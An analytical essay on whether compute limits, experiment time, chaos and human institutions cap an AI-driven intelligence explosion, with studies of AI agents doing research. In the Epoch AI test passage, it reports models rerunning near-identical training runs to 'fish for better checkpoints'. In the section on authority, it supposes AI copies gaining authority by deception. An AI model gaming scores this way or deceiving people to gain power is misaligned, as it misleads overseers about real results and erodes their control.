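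Tom Davidson's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) uses "software intelligence explosion" to mean progress that keeps accelerating on fixed hardware. Davidson thinks this could happen, but he calls a shortage of compute for experiments the best objection to it. The example assumed that twice as many researchers do twice as much research. If they all have to test their ideas on the same chips, many will spend their time waiting.

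The copies also need chips to run on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes four shortages that could weaken the loop: human labour, compute for experiments, compute for running the AI researchers, and compute for training the next model. The dispute about whether better thinking can replace computing power is mostly about compute for experiments.

### A formula with a ceiling

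To make the objection precise, Davidson borrows a formula that economists use for factories and whole economies:

Y = [a K^r + (1 − a) L^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is the pace at which methods improve, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is research effort by people or AI systems. The weight of compute relative to effort is set by a, which is between 0 and 1, and r describes how easily one can replace the other. If we count today's compute and effort as 1 each, today's pace is also 1.

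At r = 1 the formula is a weighted average, so a fixed amount of extra thinking always makes up for a lost experiment. As r approaches 0, the formula approaches K^a × L^(1−a), and each extra unit of thinking helps less than the one before, but still helps.

Below zero there is a limit. If r is −0.5, for example, L^r is one divided by the square root of L, which is 0.1 for a hundred times today's effort and 0.001 for a million times. With unlimited effort that term disappears and leaves

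Y = [a K^r]^(1/r) = a^(1/r) × K.

With a = 0.5 and today's compute, the ceiling is 4 times the present pace at r = −0.5 (0.5^(−2)) and 32 times at r = −0.2 (0.5^(−5)). Only more compute can raise these ceilings. The table shows how the pace approaches them.

| Research effort, compared with today | Pace at r = −0.5 | Pace at r = −0.2 | Pace at r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
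| 1,000 times | 3.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 4.0 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 32 | no limit |

With ten times the effort, the values in the three columns are still close together. A company early in the loop could see its research speed up noticeably and still be unable to tell whether a ceiling was near.

A ceiling of 4 would still allow methods to improve four times as fast as today, at least for a while. But if each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last, and the pace of work can't rise any further, each doubling will also take longer. The loop would then produce a burst of progress, followed by a slowdown.

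Economists usually state the same property as an elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r). An elasticity below 1 means there is a ceiling. Davidson reports that estimates of r from other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings from about 2 to 100. Epoch AI had based its version of the objection on an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which corresponds to an r of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. It isn't obvious that a figure from manufacturing applies to AI laboratories.

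### Opposite answers from the same laboratories

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research directly. They collected data on wages, staff numbers, computing prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. Over that decade, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Companies that can easily replace researchers with computing should have bought far more computing per employee, while companies that need the two in fixed proportions should have kept the ratio about the same. The ratio rose steeply, and Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean there is no ceiling. At that elasticity, a one percent rise in wages relative to the price of computing goes with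 about 2.6 percent more computing per employee.

They also tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, not just a certain amount of calculation. If a calculation becomes ten times cheaper while the largest models come to need a hundred times as many calculations, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. By this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the laboratories did not replace experiments with researchers. The estimated elasticity falls to −0.10, which is impossible in the theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

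The two answers rest on different assumptions about how large an experiment must be. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, cheaper computing has let them run more and more experiments, but if they have to test ideas near full size, the growth of the models has used up the savings.

The data are too weak to decide between these assumptions. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu took OpenAI's 2024 spending ratio, one dollar on research for every three on training, and applied it to all four companies in every year. This assumes that the number of full-sized experiments each company could run stayed constant, which they point out could make the second estimate badly wrong. If the companies ran fewer full-sized experiments as they became more expensive, the true elasticity would be higher.

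The first estimate isn't solid either. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line. Companies may also have bought more computing per employee mainly because they discovered that larger models work better. In that case, the purchases would be weak evidence of whether computing can do a researcher's job.

The choice matters a great deal for the loop. Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1, an explosion on fixed hardware requires that proportional improvements get easier to find as methods get better. In that case, a constant number of human researchers would also be enough to cause an explosion, which they consider fairly implausible.

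### Reasons to doubt a low ceiling

Davidson doubts that the ceiling is as low as the figures from other industries imply. His simplest reason is that economists have typically measured r in settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold. The loop would change that ratio by factors of thousands or millions, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. This is a good reason to distrust a ceiling of 6, and equally a ceiling of 600.

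He also notes that bottlenecks look weaker in studies that cover longer periods. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that this is because businesses eventually invent ways of working that suit whatever they have plenty of. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganize their work within days or weeks. A sceptic can answer that the researchers would have to find out which new way of working produces better models, which might require the experiments they were trying to avoid.

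In principle, thought can replace experiments completely. Davidson mentions the idea that enough AI researchers could simulate an experiment by doing all of a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. He knows this isn't feasible. A model does billions of operations to write a single token, and doing them this way would take vastly more computing than running the experiment.

A better argument is that figures from manufacturing describe what happens when a factory gets more workers, but don't cover workers who become much smarter or think much faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. If they are right, and the company's compute stayed the same, better people alone would exceed a ceiling of 4. Good researchers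 probably achieve this partly by choosing experiments well, which means substituting better thinking for computing power. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and the respondents have never seen such a company.

The most important dispute is about how large experiments need to be. Davidson points out that when methods become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability on the same chips. Sceptics reply that only experiments close to the largest scale matter, and that better methods don't increase the number of these experiments because the largest models grow more capable too.

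Davidson gives two reasons why near-full-sized experiments may not be essential. First, researchers may be able to predict full-scale results from smaller and smaller tests. Second, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years, so the world can run fewer near-full-sized experiments than before. If they were essential, he argues, progress in methods should have slowed down, and it hasn't.

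The historical argument is suggestive, but the number of researchers grew over the same years and may have made up for the lost experiments. Estimates of past progress are also so uncertain that they could hide a large slowdown. His first answer is harder to accept for improvements such as the transformer, which save little computing power at small scale. A laboratory that ran only small tests would have to measure how the advantage grows with scale, which takes a range of experiments and some luck in extrapolating.

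Davidson also thinks there are several routes to better AI, such as better experiments, better tools around existing models, and training data that the models produce themselves. The formula describes a process that stalls when one ingredient runs short, but AI might keep progressing as long as one of these routes works. He finds a maximum speed below 10 implausible and doubts one below 30. He admits that a sceptic could accept a low maximum. His figures come from thinking about what unlimited researchers could do and from talking to people in the field, so someone with different intuitions has little reason to change their mind.

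He concludes that r is most likely between −0.2 and 0. In that range, limited compute would not slow the loop much at first but could later. He estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance of an explosion, which he defines as methods improving enough within a year, without more hardware, to match the effect of 100,000 times as much training compute.

### AI agents as independent researchers

The argument so far assumes that AI systems can do research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how Epoch AI tested this using a discovery people had already made, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper about it. Epoch AI gave each model 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and each had to invent its own technique that beat a strong existing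 one.

By a generous count, Sol's technique achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. It also made training much slower, and Epoch AI credited it with 15 percent after adjusting for this. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. When they made no progress, both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

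Newer models that already seemed to know the technique did better but still fell short of the original result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Besides having the right idea, a model therefore had to make it work and recognise when a failure could be fixed.

These results are a reason not to count a million copies of a model as a million researchers. But the comparison somewhat favors the humans, because Epoch AI chose a human method that had succeeded, and many human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours would also have found nothing worth publishing. The test also provides little evidence about r. To learn how far thinking can replace experiments, Epoch AI would have to vary the amount of each, for example by giving one group of agents a tenth of the GPU time and ten times as long to think.

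*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested a less well-defined task. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 were given the main research questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own thinking, and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading conference. The two papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

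The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired faulty GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and completed long literature reviews without human help, although nine of the eleven colleagues who made a prediction had expected them to get stuck on errors. The reviewers also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents dropped good hypotheses after small, unconvincing tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and continued in the same direction.

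Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so a lack of computing power evidently didn't hold them back. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time or money would have changed much. This bears on the reverse of Davidson's question, because computing power failed to replace judgment. More computing did help in one respect, since earlier trials with the model's reasoning switched off had produced even worse papers. When GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one of the tasks, it failed in nearly all the same ways but mismanaged its budget differently. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to develop the best one.

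Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written what they were grading. Kirgis and colleagues also say that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research.

It is also unclear how much this kind of research matters to the loop. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, AI as Normal Technology's summary of the study, says fast progress is likely where a computer can check success, such as in making existing systems run more efficiently, but is unlikely to lead to an explosion. A company that can turn enough of its research into problems with a measurable score might not need agents with good judgment about open questions.

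### Anthropic's doubled pace

People at a laboratory can also work with its agents, choosing the questions and judging the results while the agents write the code and run the experiments. From August to October 2026, METR had staff inside Anthropic to find out how much faster this makes the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they were between March 2024 and October 2025.

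The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. It also found that AI systems can't yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training, which fits the results of Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues.

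Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if research effort and compute both matter, researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two to double overall progress. Ability depends on both methods and training compute, so if only the methods sped up, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If effort and experiments are equally important and r = 0, the pace of improvement in methods rises with the square root of effort, so effort must have grown four- to ninefold. Cotra thinks tenfold is plausible by now, since the easiest improvements are gone. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

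An earlier estimate, in a July note by METR (2026), was based on code output at Anthropic, where staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR calculated that this increase alone implies that researchers became more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that a doubled pace rules out the strongest bottleneck views, but not a bottleneck that takes effect later. He says his opinion about compute has changed only slightly, although he now expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did.

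The formula supports his caution. Cotra's 4- to 9-fold growth in effort assumes r = 0. At r = −0.5, effort would have to grow 6- to 42-fold to produce the same acceleration in methods. The 12-fold gain reported by Anthropic's staff fits a ceiling of 4 about as well as no ceiling. Only a very low ceiling, such as the factor of 2 implied by r = −1, looks hard to reconcile with METR's findings.

Even that conclusion holds only if experimental compute grew no faster than before. Karthik Tadepalli argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that it probably did grow faster, because a company whose researchers have more ideas to test has a strong incentive to buy more chips. METR excluded faster growth in training compute, but a company can expand its experimental compute separately. In Tadepalli's model, the pace of progress is proportional to effort^0.55 × compute^0.45.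 If both grew fourfold, the pace would too, whereas a fourfold increase in effort alone would raise it only 2.1-fold. He calculates that allowing for such growth in compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

METR's staff saw evidence that might partly settle whether better thinking can replace computing power, but Anthropic redacted most of what they found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR reported no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis bears on the question more directly than the rest of the assessment, and readers have to rely on METR's account of it. METR did see the data, and it took no payment from Anthropic. But a bottleneck that can't be seen when research moves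 at twice the old pace could still appear at five times the old pace.

Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomized trials, which would avoid many of these difficulties. A company could give some of its teams ten times as much AI help as others while keeping everyone's chips the same. By the formula, those teams would work 2.3 times as fast if the ceiling were 4 and 3.2 times as fast if there were none. Research projects vary so much that this difference would be hard to measure. With a thousand times as much help, the teams would work 3.8 times as fast with the ceiling and 32 times as fast without it. That difference would be easy to measure, but the trial would require AI systems that could use such an increase productively.

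## From thought to effects in the world

In his debate with Aaronson, Pinker wrote that "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold". Thinking faster doesn't shorten a clinical trial or a particle accelerator experiment, so a scientist who thinks faster spends a larger share of the time waiting for results.

Suppose a research project takes ten years, eight spent on thinking and two on experiments. Researchers who thought a thousand times as fast would finish the thinking in about three days, but the experiments would still take two years, so the whole project would go only about five times as fast. Researchers who thought a million times as fast would save less than three more days.

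In general, if experiments take up a fraction f of the time and thinking becomes s times as fast, research speeds up by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s).

However large s becomes, the result never exceeds 1/f. The formula also overstates the benefit of faster thinking, because it assumes that nobody thinks while an experiment is running. Researchers who already use the waiting time to think gain less from thinking faster.

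### Doing without some of the experiments

The calculation keeps the experiments the same, but a better thinker may need fewer. The table shows how many times faster research becomes if thinking speeds up a thousandfold and experiments also take less time in total.

| Share of time now spent on experiments | Same experiments | Half the experiments | A tenth of the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 20 |
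| 20% | 5 | 10 | 48 |
| 5% | 20 | 39 | 168 |
| 1% | 91 | 167 | 503 |

In the second row, halving the number of experiments doubles the pace of research. Doubling the speed of thought once more would raise the factor only from 4.98 to 4.99. At this point, choosing experiments well helps far more than thinking faster.

Existing evidence can take the place of a new experiment. Mateus Araújo, commenting under Aaronson's post, argued that special relativity needed only Newtonian mechanics and the theory of electromagnetism, which physicists had by 1862, so a superintelligence could have worked it out then, 43 years before Einstein did. General relativity also needed some advanced geometry, but mathematicians developed that without experiments, so Araújo thought a superintelligence could have worked out that theory 53 years early.

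Some evidence for general relativity was already available. In 1859, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, a discrepancy that Einstein's theory later explained. Le Verrier attributed it to an undiscovered planet near the Sun, which was reasonable because he had correctly predicted Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Astronomers had to search the sky to learn that he was wrong this time. A very fast thinker in 1862 might have come up with both explanations in an afternoon, but would still have needed telescope observations to choose between them.

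Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a similar example from biology in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but they took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei concludes that smarter scientists could have made this discovery and many others years earlier. They probably could have saved some of the 25 years, but biologists needed part of that time for experiments that established what CRISPR does in bacteria.

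Better thinking can also make each experiment more likely to succeed. In August 2026, Anthropic published results from a project in which Claude designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that a laboratory tested 1,320 of the designs and 354 worked. The success rate was between 22 and 35 percent, depending on the setup, compared with a typical 10 to 15 percent. At the typical rate, a laboratory would have needed to test about 2,400 to 3,500 designs to find as many binders.

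This avoided roughly half of the tests or more, though the comparison is loose because some targets are easier than others. Part of the reduction came from computing power. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, the models could use up to 12,500 hours on H100 chips in a 48-hour session, which is about 260 chips running continuously. The models used the chips to run existing design and folding software and to screen candidates before anyone made a protein. But laboratories test many designs at the same time, so testing fewer saves more money than time. It saves time mainly if a higher success rate makes another round of testing unnecessary.

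A very good idea can also be tested with a smaller experiment. Suppose half of all patients recover from a disease without treatment. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs roughly 1,600 patients in each group to show that a drug raises this to 55 percent, but only about 20 in each group to show that a drug raises it to 90 percent. Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The mRNA COVID vaccines worked very well and received approval in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been possible.

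But greater intellectual ability shortens the testing needed to show that a drug works much more than the testing needed to show that it is safe. A drug that cures nearly everyone can still have a dangerous side effect in one person in a thousand, which a trial of twenty patients will almost never reveal.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei suggests asking how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon. In economists' terms, this is the marginal return to intelligence, or the benefit of one more unit of it. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and he thinks very intelligent AI will likewise be held back by shortages of other things it needs. This extends to the whole world the worry that a shortage of chips for experiments could limit AI research.

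He lists five such limits. Cells, animals and machines run at their own speed. Data may not exist yet, as in particle physics, where ingenious people have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Laws, habits and governments restrict what anyone can do. Physical laws also set limits, for example on the speed of signals and the density of transistors.

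All but the last of these limits can loosen with time. An AI system might invent a cell-culture test that replaces an animal test, design a bigger particle accelerator or help to improve the clinical trial system. Amodei therefore expects the limits to constrain AI severely at first, and AI to find ways around most of them later. He guesses that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He assumes millions of copies of a model that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners, thinks 10 to 100 times as fast as people and can direct laboratory work.

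That is a tenfold speed-up. If thinking becomes 100 times as fast, the formula for Pinker's claim gives that result when unavoidable waiting makes up about 9 percent of the time research takes now. If the share is 30 percent, research gets only about three times as fast. Amodei, who used to work in biology, gives reasons for optimism. He thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in the field, and that the same few people keep making these discoveries. He also thinks many of the discoveries don't depend on each other, in which case laboratories can pursue them at the same time. But he offers no measurement of the share of unavoidable waiting, and he runs a company that sells AI.

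In *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), the economist Tyler Cowen agreed with much of Amodei's essay but expected slower progress. He considers human imperfections and institutional and legal constraints more binding than Amodei does.

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, an essay for the magazine Persuasion, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that economic growth today is not limited by a shortage of intelligence. People collectively have more cognitive ability than ever before, he says, but growth depends on building real objects, and land, water and energy are limited. Designers also have to build a product, watch it fail and change it, many times over. He thinks no superintelligence could simulate material objects well enough to avoid this.

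He is too pessimistic about simulation, at least as a general rule. Kovac, in *What does OpenAI’s blockbuster mathematics proof mean for the real world?*, quotes Justin Beroz, who runs an engineering company that specialises in turbulence. Beroz says that developing a new airliner can take a decade and cost $30 billion, and that about half of the time and money goes into physical prototypes and wind tunnels. He blames bad software, and says that engineers outside fluid engineering do have good tools for simulating a design in advance. So the amount of trial and error varies between fields, and better methods or more computing power can reduce it. If simulation replaced all of this physical testing, an airliner that takes a decade to develop would take about five years, which would be very valuable but would only double the pace.

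Fukuyama's best example is political. He heard an engineer from a leading AI company suggest that advanced AI could soon bring clean water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that we already know what a good water system looks like. Residents don't want to pay more, workers at the water authority fear for their jobs, shopkeepers object to torn-up streets and the finance minister has other priorities. In some cities, armed gangs buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices. He says a machine might understand these obstacles perfectly and still have no way to overcome them.

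The last step doesn't quite follow. A good negotiator with no more authority than the machine might find a way to compensate the workers, or a route for the pipes that spares most of the shops. Engineers can also sometimes avoid a political obstacle. Mobile phones reached hundreds of millions of people whose governments had never provided them with a landline, and a cheap enough household filter might bring clean water to people whose governments haven't supplied it. But these ideas help only if someone with authority adopts the plan or somebody makes and sells the filter. More thought can improve the odds of success in such a city, but it seems unlikely to improve them a thousandfold.

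### Prediction and control

In some cases even perfect reasoning about the available facts gives a poor forecast. A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. Someone who measures the starting state a thousand times as accurately can forecast only about ten days further ahead. Another thousandfold improvement gives ten more. In symbols, if the error doubles every d days, starts at e and becomes intolerable at E, the forecast is useful for

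d × log₂(E/e) days.

The time over which a chaotic system can be predicted grows only with the logarithm of the precision of the initial measurements, so even large gains in precision extend forecasts only a little. Weather is harder still to predict, because the smallest disturbances in the air grow fastest. After about ten days, detailed weather simulations are less accurate than the historical average for the place and season. An extremely intelligent system could build better instruments and models, but each further day of forecasting would require much more effort than the last.

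Chaos limits prediction much more than it limits control. Nobody can calculate where a pinball will be after a dozen bounces, yet good players keep it in play for a long time by watching it and correcting its course with the flippers. A pilot doesn't need to predict every gust to land a plane. People also prepare for weather they can't predict, for instance by building roofs. And some statistics of a chaotic system are predictable, so a farmer can rely on summer being warmer than winter.

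The same probably holds for people and markets. A system that tried to predict today what a minister will say in a meeting next year would almost certainly fail, however much computing power it had. One that could watch events and adjust its advice every week might do well. Access therefore matters more where chaos rules out a long plan, because the system needs up-to-date information and somebody who keeps acting on its advice, and a data center doesn't provide either by itself.

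### Authority and cooperation

In May 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described a conversation in which he had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel had run into the circularity of goal-based definitions. He concluded that if intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people don't have the most of it, and "the physicists are not running the world".

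In his view, power comes mostly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to work with you. Trump is powerful because the American government gives him authority and hundreds of millions of people consider that government legitimate. Games such as Go are a misleading guide to power, because their designers made them to reward only strategic reasoning. A model that gets better at programming may therefore gain very little political power.

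A commenter on the essay raised a fair objection by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Leaders also need charisma, ambition and luck, so the most intelligent person rarely wins, but intelligence can still be a large advantage. To learn how much it helps, we would have to compare leaders with everyone who never came close to power, not only with physicists.

Patel also mentions Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Britain had many people like Trevithick, and their inventions helped it build a global empire. Aaronson's phrase about shaping the world could mean either changing the world or controlling how it changes. Trevithick's ability changed the world a great deal, but he had hardly any control over the result. AI systems could likewise transform industry while people decide what to do with the systems' inventions.

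Patel expects fully automated companies to outcompete other companies by ordinary capitalist means, and doesn't expect a single AI to outthink everyone. Another reader replied that a single AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself and its copies may communicate with one another much more easily than with people.

If cooperation is the source of power, computing power matters more, because chips determine how many copies can cooperate. But the copies can only supply cooperation among themselves. A company of a million copies still needs a bank account, customers, suppliers and someone who can sign a contract, and courts and governments have to recognise what it owns. Authority over other people has to come from those people. They may readily give it if the copies do good work for little money, as shareholders already give authority to managers they have never met. The copies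 might also obtain it by deception. Either way, intellectual ability helps a system gain authority, but how much it gains depends on how willing others are to give it.

### Adoption at human speed

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, emphasises how long people take to put an invention to use. They compare AI to the Industrial Revolution, so by "normal" they don't mean minor. They expect AI's effects to depend on the same slow steps as those of electricity.

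In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides the process into four stages, each with its own kind of evidence. Invention produces a method such as the language model. Benchmarks measure how good the method is, so a record score is evidence about this stage only. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as a code editor with built-in AI, and researchers can test whether the product makes people more productive. The third stage is early adoption, which surveys track. The fourth is adaptation, and economic statistics eventually show whether people and organisations have adapted.

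According to the slides, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. This use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent, which implies that AI made people 25 percent more productive while they were using it. The formula for experiments also applies here, with the hours worked without AI replacing the experiments. If AI had made the work done with it instantaneous, productivity would have risen by at most 3.6 percent. The figures date from an early stage of adoption and are surely higher now, but they show why a much better model may have little effect until people use it for more of their work.

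In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) considers the framework correct unless some discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves, makes future effects very different from past ones. Even then, he doesn't think any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He also observes that AI researchers and programmers were among the first who had to adapt. This isn't surprising, since people who build the tools at an AI company, unlike staff in hospitals and town halls, can start using them the same day, without a salesman or a regulator.

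Cost is part of the reason. *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, by Neil Thompson and Damian Saccocio (2026), describes a study of about 1,000 tasks that involve looking at things, such as checking ingredients for spoilage. At the costs of the time, automation was worthwhile for tasks that accounted for only 23 percent of the wages employers paid for all of them. Suppose a system for checking ingredients costs $50,000 a year. A bread factory that pays inspectors $300,000 a year should buy it, but a corner bakery where somebody spends 15 minutes a day on the task, at $20 an hour, would save less than $2,000 a year in wages.

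Customers of a general-purpose language model pay by the token, so they avoid most of this fixed cost, but they may have to check what the model produces. In more recent work by the MIT group, experienced workers graded AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks and found the best models' work usable without changes about two thirds of the time.

Suppose a task takes a person an hour, and checking a model's attempt takes 10 minutes. If the model fails a third of the time and the person then redoes the task, the average time per task is 10 minutes of checking plus 20 minutes of rework, or 30 minutes. The employer saves half of the labour, and a faster model wouldn't save any more. A model that succeeds 99 percent of the time cuts the average to under 11 minutes, nearly all of it checking. The employer can save most of that remaining time only by trusting the model enough to stop checking,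 and 99 percent reliability may not justify that trust if a mistake could kill someone.

### A cipher withdrawn overnight

These obstacles mattered very little in the case of HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which computers use to confirm that a message or website is genuine. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering it as a standard that would remain secure against quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported on 28 July that Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The one researcher involved wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on organising the project. According to The Hacker News (2026), HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day because enlarging its keys to restore the lost security would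 have made it uncompetitive.

HAWK hides a secret in a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with very many dimensions. The cryptographers Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make the secret much easier to find, but nobody had found one that an attacker could use until Claude did. One of Claude's agents dismissed the idea too early, and another then worked out how to exploit it.

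For HAWK-512, one of the versions meant for real use, the new idea cut the estimated number of elementary operations in an attack from 2^150 to 2^108. That helped an attacker as much as a computer about four trillion times as fast would have. Still, no one could carry out the attack, because a machine that performed a billion billion of these operations a second would need around ten million years. More computing power would have made almost no difference, but the better idea ended HAWK's candidacy because a standard needs a comfortable margin of safety.

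Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, at least four weeks before they withdrew HAWK. That is more than ten times as long as Claude needed to find the attack. The process looks faster when measured from the public announcement. Qtonic Quantum (2026) reports that another cryptographer confirmed the attack within about five hours of the announcement and that the designers withdrew HAWK some 12 hours later.

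People had also come close to the same result. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) quotes Van Gent as saying that only one modest step had been missing. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says that three or four earlier attacks had nearly succeeded and that a human reached similar results later the same week. Without Claude, HAWK might have lasted only a little longer. Ducas considers finding the right direction the harder part of research, and people had already done that.

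Anthropic's second result, an attack on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher, had no such effect. The full cipher scrambles a message in ten rounds, and this attack works against seven. Claude made the best known attack 200 to 800 times as fast, but an attacker still has to choose 2^105 messages and get them all encrypted with the same key. At a billion messages a second, that would take about a quadrillion years. The speed-up doesn't reduce the number of messages required, so only an attack that needs far fewer would make a practical difference.

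The two attacks also differed in how easily people could check them. Anyone can run the attack on the smallest version of HAWK and see whether the recovered key signs a message correctly. The AES attack needs far too much computation to run in full. Claude found it in about a week, and Anthropic says two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was right. They weren't experts in cryptography, so specialists might have been quicker. A model that explained its results better might also have shortened the check.

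### Results that are still waiting

The proof that a fluid can reach infinite speed under the Navier–Stokes equations is a greater intellectual achievement than the attack on HAWK, but its practical effect so far is close to zero. When Kovac asked what it changes for engineers, Beroz answered "not much". Engineers already use the equations successfully for wings, weather and blood flow, and have always regarded them as an approximation. The proof concerns a contrived situation that almost certainly never occurs in a real fluid.

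The theorem's methods may eventually lead to better simulations, but nobody knows when or whether they will. Until then, aircraft designers would benefit more from extra computing power than from another theorem of this kind. Simulating every eddy in a turbulent flow takes roughly a thousand times as much calculation when the flow's Reynolds number, which rises with speed and size, increases tenfold. Because the amount of calculation grows so steeply, better approximations, which take intellectual ability to develop, would help even more than extra computing power.

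The third case comes from biology. In September, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had found a previously unknown group of enzymes next to a repeating pattern in DNA. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that about 950 agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours, or nearly 20,000 hours of work in total. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research in Copenhagen, said the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work his team there had shared with Claude, though he didn't accuse anyone of deliberate copying.

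The function of the enzymes described in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) was still unknown in early October. The discovery came from noticing something odd in existing data, a task that suits a large number of agents very well. To find out what an enzyme does, someone has to produce it, mix it with the right molecules and see what happens. Another thousand agents could save some experiments by suggesting likelier functions to test, but they couldn't make the cells in the dish grow faster.

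Anthropic points out that CRISPR began as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA, and that an enzyme from a Yellowstone hot spring became the basis of PCR, the standard method for copying DNA. But we remember these oddities because they turned out to be useful. Most oddities probably don't, and it is too early to tell whether this one will.

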